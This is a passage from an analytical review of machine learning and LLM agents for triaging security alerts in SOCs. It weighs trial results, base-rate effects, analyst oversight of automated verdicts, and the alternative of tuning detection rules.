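| Category's past record alone | 95% | 12% |

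DeepCASE's 33% miss rate is misleading because it includes attack alerts that DeepCASE declined to score, which in practice would go to an analyst. In an average test run, DeepCASE left about 8,600 of 127,000 alerts unscored, and about 6,400 of those belonged to attacks. It missed 6.8% of the attack alerts it did score. AACT missed 9%, but it also had to judge the difficult alerts that DeepCASE left unscored. The extra work for analysts would be moderate, since most of the unscored alerts formed 99 new groups. At ten sequences per group, an analyst would have to inspect 990 sequences.

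The baseline did almost as well as AACT. Turcotte and colleagues attribute this to the simulated data, which had only 93 alert categories and less noise than real SOC data. AACT beat a similar baseline on Sophos's own alerts too, but the most influential feature there was also how often analysts had investigated that alert category for that customer. So alerts do repeat, as the optimistic view assumes, and a SOC could get part of the benefit just by counting its past decisions.

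These percentages are weak evidence of which system would save more work in a given SOC. AACT removed 95% of the simulated alerts but 61% of the live ones, because Sophos had already filtered out much of the easily identified noise.

### Trials with analysts

Other products leave the final decision to a person and try to make that person faster or more accurate. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts suspicious emails that employees report. An earlier Microsoft trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security Whitepaper* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024), tested an assistant that summarizes incidents and explains attackers' scripts. *Beyond the Hype* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) tested an investigation platform from Dropzone AI. All three trials randomly assigned participants to groups.

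| Trial | Participants | Task | Reported speed | Reported accuracy | Vendor's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bono | 167 analysts | Judge 25 reported emails | Up to 6.5 times as many attacks found per minute | Up to 77% higher | Microsoft ran it |
| Edelman and colleagues | 147 professionals | Analyze two simulated attacks | About 23% faster | 7% higher | Microsoft ran it |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 148 analysts | Investigate two escalated alerts | 45% and 61% faster | 22% and 29% higher | Dropzone supported it |

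Bono's trial is the most relevant to alert fatigue because it tested triage itself. One group worked without the agent. A second group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and the emails it classified as malicious were at the front of their queue. A third group had the same queue order but didn't know that an agent had set it.

The figure of 6.5 is partly calculated. Participants reviewed the whole queue, and Bono then worked out what would have happened if the agent had closed every email it judged harmless, as the product does. About 83% of the gain came from not reviewing those emails, which is unsurprising because only about 12% of the reported emails were malicious. A perfect agent would remove the other 88%, making analysts 8.5 times as productive if every email took equally long to review and they caught the same share of attacks.

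The agent judged all 93 emails in the original collection correctly, but Microsoft measured its precision and detection rate at about 80% on larger samples. At that level the gain falls to 5 times, or 3.1 times if a fifth of the emails are malicious. The accuracy figure, which is the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate), rose from 0.53 to 0.93 with a perfect agent but only to 0.77 with an 80% one. Nearly all of this smaller increase came from fewer false alarms, and the share of attacks caught did not change significantly.

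To test whether analysts relied on the agent too much, Bono reversed some of its verdicts and attached plausible but wrong reasons. When the agent called a harmless email malicious, analysts agreed 54% of the time, while the group without the agent misjudged 48% of the same kind of email, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference was much larger when the agent called an attack harmless. Analysts who saw that verdict missed 46% of these attacks, compared with 17% in the group without the agent.

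Bono concludes that there is little benefit in showing analysts the emails the agent labels harmless, because they will mostly agree with the label. But analysts caught 54% of the attacks the agent had wrongly cleared, and closing those emails automatically would have caught none. Whether this review is worth analysts' time depends on how many attacks the agent clears and how much damage each could do, and the trial measured neither in a working SOC.

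The earlier Copilot trial found smaller gains on a wider range of work. Professionals scored 9.74 out of 15 with the assistant and 9.07 without it. With the assistant, they were faster overall but 26% slower at choosing a response, possibly because it often took more than 20 seconds to open. Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment*, a promotional summary of the trial, leaves out the slower task. Incident summaries written with the assistant contained 49% more of the key facts, but participants could paste in the assistant's own summary. The language model that graded the summaries also did not check for unsupported claims.

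In a separate trial with 149 novices, the assistant improved accuracy by 35%. Those who used it believed it had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the group without it took only five minutes longer. Many in the group without it gave up early, so the true saving may have been larger than five minutes. Still, the gap between perceived and measured savings is a good reason not to rely on satisfaction scores, such as the 97% of professionals who wanted to use the assistant again.

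The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, says that Dropzone AI had no influence on the content of its research, but the company is a corporate member and uses the results in its marketing. The alliance's announced accuracy improvements of 22% and 29% are also hard to reconcile with Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025). That article gives accuracy as 97% against 86% in the first scenario and 85% against 81% in the second, which are relative improvements of only 13% and 5%. The two sets of figures may come from different measures of accuracy, but the speed gains are consistent across both accounts.

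The trial provides little evidence on fatigue. From the first investigation to the second, completeness fell by 29% in the manual group and by 16% in the assisted group. But the second case may have been harder to document, and two investigations are weak evidence of how analysts tire over a shift. Participants also worked only on alerts that had already passed triage, so the trial could not show whether the platform would reduce the queue.

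### How few studies come from working SOCs

Ndichu and colleagues graded the evidence in 87 core studies of AI for handling alerts. Sixty-five relied on public benchmarks or simulated attacks. Thirteen had only limited or synthetic data, or no quantitative evaluation. The other nine had what the reviewers class as production or field evidence.

Even a count of nine is generous. It includes Yang and colleagues' measurement of alerts, which did not test a remedy, and Microsoft's Copilot trial, which tested novices in an environment built for the experiment. A third study recorded what 45 analysts asked GPT-4 over ten months, but not whether its answers improved their decisions. The other six are peer-reviewed tests of actual systems. Four of those share authors with the review, although other members of the review team graded them. The DeepCASE evaluation, one of the remaining two, used recorded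 alerts.

Some of the six report impressive results. A 2021 system from the reviewers' own group detected 99.6% of highly critical alerts at one organization, with a false-positive rate of 0.001%. That rate meets Axelsson's standard of 1 in 100,000, though the system judged alerts that other tools had already raised. Outsiders cannot easily check the result because the system's features are not public.

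The evidence is weakest for linking scattered alerts into a single attack. None of the 30 studies in that category used a working SOC. Only one of all 87 studies tested its system in more than one environment, and Ndichu and colleagues say that models trained in one SOC consistently fail to generalize to others. For example, a model may learn that a particular machine is always harmless because it is the local vulnerability scanner. AACT's separate rates for each customer should help, but the reviewers treat AACT only as supporting evidence because they added it after their search closed in April 2026. They advise treating the published figures as upper bounds and note that reported gains were smaller in the few production deployments they cite.

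## The case that machine learning moves the burden elsewhere

Skeptics accept that automated triage shortens the queue. They argue that it moves the work and the risk elsewhere, because unless someone checks the alerts a model closes, its mistakes go unnoticed.

### How LLM agents close real attacks

Tsegai and colleagues built a test called ALERT-BENCH to measure how reliably LLM agents triage alerts. They took four days of logs recorded on a network under staged attack and replayed them through a working SIEM. An agent starts with one alert and must search the SIEM for anything else it needs before closing or escalating the alert. The sample had 1,247 alerts, 225 of which belonged to attacks.

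The October 2026 study tested five ways of organizing an agent, all with GPT-4.1, an April 2025 model that was by then well behind the best available. All five missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%. The best agent was also the simplest, making up to three searches and then giving a verdict. The other four searched step by step, took a majority vote of three investigations, criticized their own verdicts, or wrote themselves checking questions.

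One cause was that agents treated an empty search as a sign that an alert was harmless. When the step-by-step agent found no records, it closed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. A search can come back empty because the agent looked in the wrong place. Across all five agents, closing an alert after finding nothing was right 937 times and wrong 211 times, and those 211 errors made up about a third of the missed attacks. In a SOC where one alert in 10,000 belongs to an attack, the same habit would be wrong only about once in 10,000 times, so the errors would not show up in overall accuracy.

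Self-review made the agents' verdicts less accurate. The agent that criticized its own verdicts corrected 16 but changed 79 from right to wrong, and its false escalations rose from 8 to 65. The agent that used checking questions corrected 25 but changed 132 from right to wrong, and the number of attack alerts it escalated fell from 121 to 67.

### A design that misses fewer attacks

Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, which divides the investigation of an alert among several agents. The first gathers evidence and gives a verdict. The second receives the evidence and the verdict, but not the reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. The third, the judge, either decides or asks for more evidence. It can close an alert only if there is evidence of an innocent explanation or the search was sufficiently complete.

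With the same model, AIDA missed only seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, while the five earlier agents escalated between 8.5% and 14.0%. A perfect system would have escalated 18.0%, the share of alerts that were attacks, and only 12 of AIDA's 230 escalations were false.

The challenger and the judge did not reduce the misses, however. The judge overturned 31 verdicts, all of them escalations of harmless alerts, so the first agent had reached the 3.1% miss rate alone. Its instructions may explain that rate, because they describe closing an alert as the riskier decision and state that, for scans, the alert's own content is often the only clue. That is a strong hint in a test where 223 of the 225 attack alerts came from scans and similar probing. The researchers had also adjusted the instructions using other alerts from the same four days.

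The test was also easy because two web-server rules produced 220 of the attack alerts and no harmless ones, so escalating everything from those two rules would have beaten AIDA. Nobody could have picked them in advance, but a system that counts past decisions, as AACT does, might have learned the pattern quickly. AIDA also had encouraging results in a second scenario with more varied attacks, though it included only 20 attack alerts. AIDA caught 19 of them and wrongly escalated two of the 317 harmless alerts.

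### The base rate again

Attacks made up 18% of the alerts in the first scenario and 6% in the second. In a real queue they can be far rarer, as in the measurement of about 0.01% by Yang and colleagues. Imagine a SOC with 100,000 alerts a day, ten of which belong to attacks. AIDA wrongly escalated 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts in the main test, or about 1.2%. At that rate it would send analysts about 1,170 false escalations a day along with the ten real ones. The same calculation works for the other systems:

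| System | Precision in the test | Attack alerts caught per day, out of 10 | False escalations per day | Precision on the imagined day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest agent | 99% | 6.0 | 100 | 6% |
| AIDA's first agent, before review | 84% | 9.7 | 4,210 | 0.2% |
| AIDA | 95% | 9.7 | 1,170 | 0.8% |
| AIDA, second scenario | 90% | 9.5 | 630 | 1.5% |

These figures are rough because the simplest agent's published scores imply only one false escalation in the whole test, and a second would double its daily total. The harmless alerts were also unusually uniform: 96% were mail logins, encrypted-connection notices or generic IDS events. AIDA's task would be harder in a SOC that had already filtered out such alerts.

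AIDA would cut the queue by 99% and lose almost none of the attacks, but analysts would still see about 120 false escalations for every real one. At twelve alerts an hour, the pace Erbacher assumed, the remaining queue would take 99 hours of work a day. That would require 12 people on eight-hour shifts, more than the typical SOC employs.

Both are right, and which point matters more depends on the size of the queue. At 3,000 alerts a day, about the average in Vectra's survey, AIDA would produce 35 false escalations, or three hours of work. At 100,000, moving from the simplest agent to AIDA would catch nearly four more attack alerts a day but would also add more than 1,000 false escalations. Whether that is worthwhile also depends on how many attacks those alerts represent. If all ten attack alerts came from one intrusion, the six that the simplest agent caught might be enough.

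AIDA's false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000 for half of its escalations to be real on the imagined day. A test with 1,022 harmless alerts is too small to show whether any system achieves that rate.

Running the agents also costs money. AIDA's use of GPT-4.1 cost about $0.11 per alert, or almost $11,000 a day for 100,000 alerts. A small open-weight model, Qwen3.5 9B, matched GPT-4.1's scores on a sample of 300 alerts, so the cost could fall a lot.

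### Who checks the verdicts?

Mistakes are hard to find among the alerts that a system has closed. At the imagined day's volume, AIDA would close about 98,800 alerts a day and wrongly close an attack alert about once every three days. Someone who reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen closures every day would find one of these mistakes about once every ten months. Oversampling unusual alerts, as Sophos did with AACT, should work better. A SOC can also replay known attacks and check whether the system escalates them.

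Analysts have to check escalated alerts too, but published measurements of how long this takes in a working SOC are hard to find. Tsegai and colleagues leave the effect on analysts' review effort to future work. The closest figure comes from Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), in which 72% of AI users said it had cut investigation time by at least a quarter. The average cut was about a third, which Prophet puts at 25 minutes per alert. This estimate does not separate the time spent checking the AI's verdict from the rest of the investigation. It also relies on users' impressions, and in Microsoft's Copilot trial such impressions did not match the measured savings.

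Analysts may not be very good at checking, either. In Microsoft's phishing trial, they often accepted the agent's wrong "harmless" verdicts.

### Models that learn from analysts

AACT and DeepCASE learn from analysts which alerts are harmless, so they can also learn analysts' mistakes. Moosmann and colleagues tested how well 12 analysts at a European SOC could explain their decisions. Each analyst had 30 minutes to judge six cases taken from the SOC's past alarms and write down their reasons.

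The analysts got 60 of 72 decisions right, or 83%, but the researchers classed four of the six cases as false alarms, so someone who called every case false would have scored 67%. Only 22 of the 60 correct decisions came with a valid explanation. In one case, ordinary traffic from software developers had set off the alarm. Eleven analysts correctly called it a false alarm, but only one gave a valid reason.

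The study did not involve machine learning, so its implications for training models are an inference. A model that copied these decisions would learn the verdict without the reason. It might then close alerts for similar traffic from a machine that should not be producing it. The analysts also dismissed real attacks in four of 24 decisions, though security tools had already blocked both attacks, so some analysts may have thought no further action was needed. In AACT, enough dismissals would push similar alerts below the threshold, so analysts would stop seeing them and have fewer chances to correct the mistake.

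DeepCASE can spread a mistake faster, because one decision covers a whole group of alerts. *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* describes a safeguard, which is to give the group the label of the riskiest sequence the analyst inspected. For the same study, a SOC expert marked which earlier alerts were relevant to each attack alert. In about 30% of cases, DeepCASE's attention weights had little in common with the expert's marks. But a second expert agreed with the first only about as well as DeepCASE did, so the weights may be no worse a guide than another analyst.

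The best reply is that models learn from many analysts, whose individual mistakes partly cancel out. A majority vote of Moosmann's 12 analysts would have given the official answer in all six cases. Pooling cannot correct a mistake that most analysts share, though, and the study may contain one. A case about Windows connectivity checks is listed as a false alarm in the paper, but it is labeled a true alarm in a footnote because that machine should never have sent such traffic. If the footnote is right, nine of the 12 analysts were wrong.

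The poor explanations may also make the problem look worse than it is. The analysts had about five minutes per case and little practice at writing out their reasoning, so some may have understood more than they wrote. Their written reasons matter more when LLM agents, such as Elastic's, read them.

### Fixing the rules instead

A third objection is that triage leaves the source of the alerts untouched. In *Alert Alchemy*, Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) describe machine learning for SOCs as an "end of pipe" solution because it takes the flood of alerts as given and tries to sort it. They interviewed 17 professionals who write or manage detection rules. Some described a commercial rule that treated any use of SMB1, an outdated file-sharing protocol, as malicious. Many companies still used SMB1 legitimately, and one interviewee said the rule "broke everything". A model could learn to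 close such alerts, but fixing the rule is simpler.

*Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen and Zambon, 2025) tested this idea at a commercial SOC. In about 13 months, two of its customers' networks produced about 30 million alerts and 42 incidents. A small minority of rules caused most of the noise. One raised an alert whenever someone requested the administrator page of ColdFusion, a web product, and most of its false alarms involved servers that did not run ColdFusion. The rule would raise far fewer alerts if it did so only when the server's reply showed that access had been granted.

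Other remedies include matching the attack itself instead of something that often accompanies it, making exceptions for known harmless software, and limiting how often a rule can repeat an alert. An analyst at the SOC rewrote a set of noisy rules in these ways. Over 27 days in production, the new rules raised 167,245 fewer alerts than the old ones, a drop of 98%. On a public set of recorded attacks, the new rules still detected every type of successful attack that the old ones detected.

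The 98% applies only to the rewritten rules, not to the SOC's whole queue. The 27-day live trial was also too short to show whether those rules miss attacks, since a rate of 42 incidents in 13 months would produce only about three in that time. Rules with broader patterns catch more variants of an attack, but in three of the six rule groups that the researchers compared, they also caused significantly more work.

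Better rules also help machine learning, and Vermeer and colleagues present the two as complementary. In *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, switching off noisy rules removed up to 99.6% of the irrelevant alerts and improved DeepCASE's classifications. The study used 24.5 million alerts recorded over five weeks at an educational institution. No real incident occurred in that time, so the researchers added ten replayed attacks.

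Combining rule changes with AIDA is promising because AIDA would have far fewer harmless alerts to misjudge. Suppose rule changes removed 99.6% of the harmless alerts on the imagined day and kept all ten attack alerts. AIDA would then face 400 harmless alerts and wrongly escalate about five, for a precision of 67%. The remaining alerts would probably be harder to judge, but even if AIDA wrongly escalated a tenth of them, analysts would get 40 false escalations a day instead of 1,170. The assumption that no attack alerts would be lost is weak, because the study switched off rules in hindsight.

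Tuned rules can therefore miss attacks without anyone noticing, just as a model can. All 17 of Vermeer's interviewees judged rules partly by how many alerts they raise, but only three mentioned missed attacks. Vermeer and colleagues found that SOCs have almost no way to learn from attacks their rules miss. If an analyst switches off a noisy rule, nobody sees what it would have caught, whereas a triage system at least leaves a record of the alerts it closed.

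SC Media's *Guide helps organizations evaluate AI in security operations centers* (2026) describes a guide that the vendor Prophet Security wrote with former Gartner analysts. According to the guide, AI makes broader detection rules practical because it handles the extra false positives. Such rules might catch attacks that currently raise no alert. This is an advantage, since triage cannot help with an attack that no tool has reported. But AIDA would handle only about 99% of the extra false alerts. If broader rules produced ten times as many false alerts, analysts would also get ten times as many false escalations.

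AI is also becoming a source of alerts. According to The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), AI-related SOC alerts rose 685% between February and June 2026, and 94.1% of them were noise. The effect on workload is hard to judge without the starting number, and the 5.8% that were genuine risks is a high share by SOC standards.

### Adoption has outrun practice

In Crowley's 2026 survey, 79% of SOCs used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. According to Help Net Security's *The SOC's visibility gap comes down to staffing*, the others use AI case by case, with no shared procedure for checking it. In Prophet's survey, only 40% had deployed AI, while 56% were evaluating or piloting it. The surveys may define use differently, since an analyst who occasionally asks a chatbot about a script uses AI but has not deployed an AI triage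 system.

These figures suggest that many SOCs would struggle to tell whether AI has increased their workload, because a team with no agreed way of checking verdicts is unlikely to know how often they are wrong. The figures do not show that AI has increased anyone's workload. Even Elastic, which sells AI triage, says in its *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), a page promoting Crowley's results, that the biggest AI risk in a SOC is an analyst who trusts a bad tool's output, or any tool's, without challenging it.

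Security teams' confidence in AI has not kept up with their use of it. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) covers 536 cybersecurity and IT practitioners and 57 security leaders, not all of whom work in SOCs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges*, the share of organizations using AI in their cybersecurity strategy rose from 50% in 2025 to 78%, while the share reporting "significant shortcomings" in threat detection and response rose from 45% to 63%. Lack of trust in AI decisions replaced the difficulty of connecting AI to existing systems as the most common barrier to integration, at 40%. The rise in reported shortcomings could mean that the tools work less well than expected, or that more people have used them long enough to notice their faults. Bromiley works for Prophet Security, so a bias against AI is an unlikely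 explanation.

Analysts seem to like the tools. Swimlane, which sells security automation, surveyed 500 security workers in the US and the UK (Kitson, 2026, *SOC staff generally pleased with AI's impact, but worries remain*). Most said AI made their work more satisfying, and *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* (Zorz, 2026) reports that this was true even of those who said it was holding back their skills. Many also expected entry-level jobs to become harder to get. Today's junior analysts would later have to catch an AI system's mistakes, so a loss of skill could take years to show up in missed attacks.
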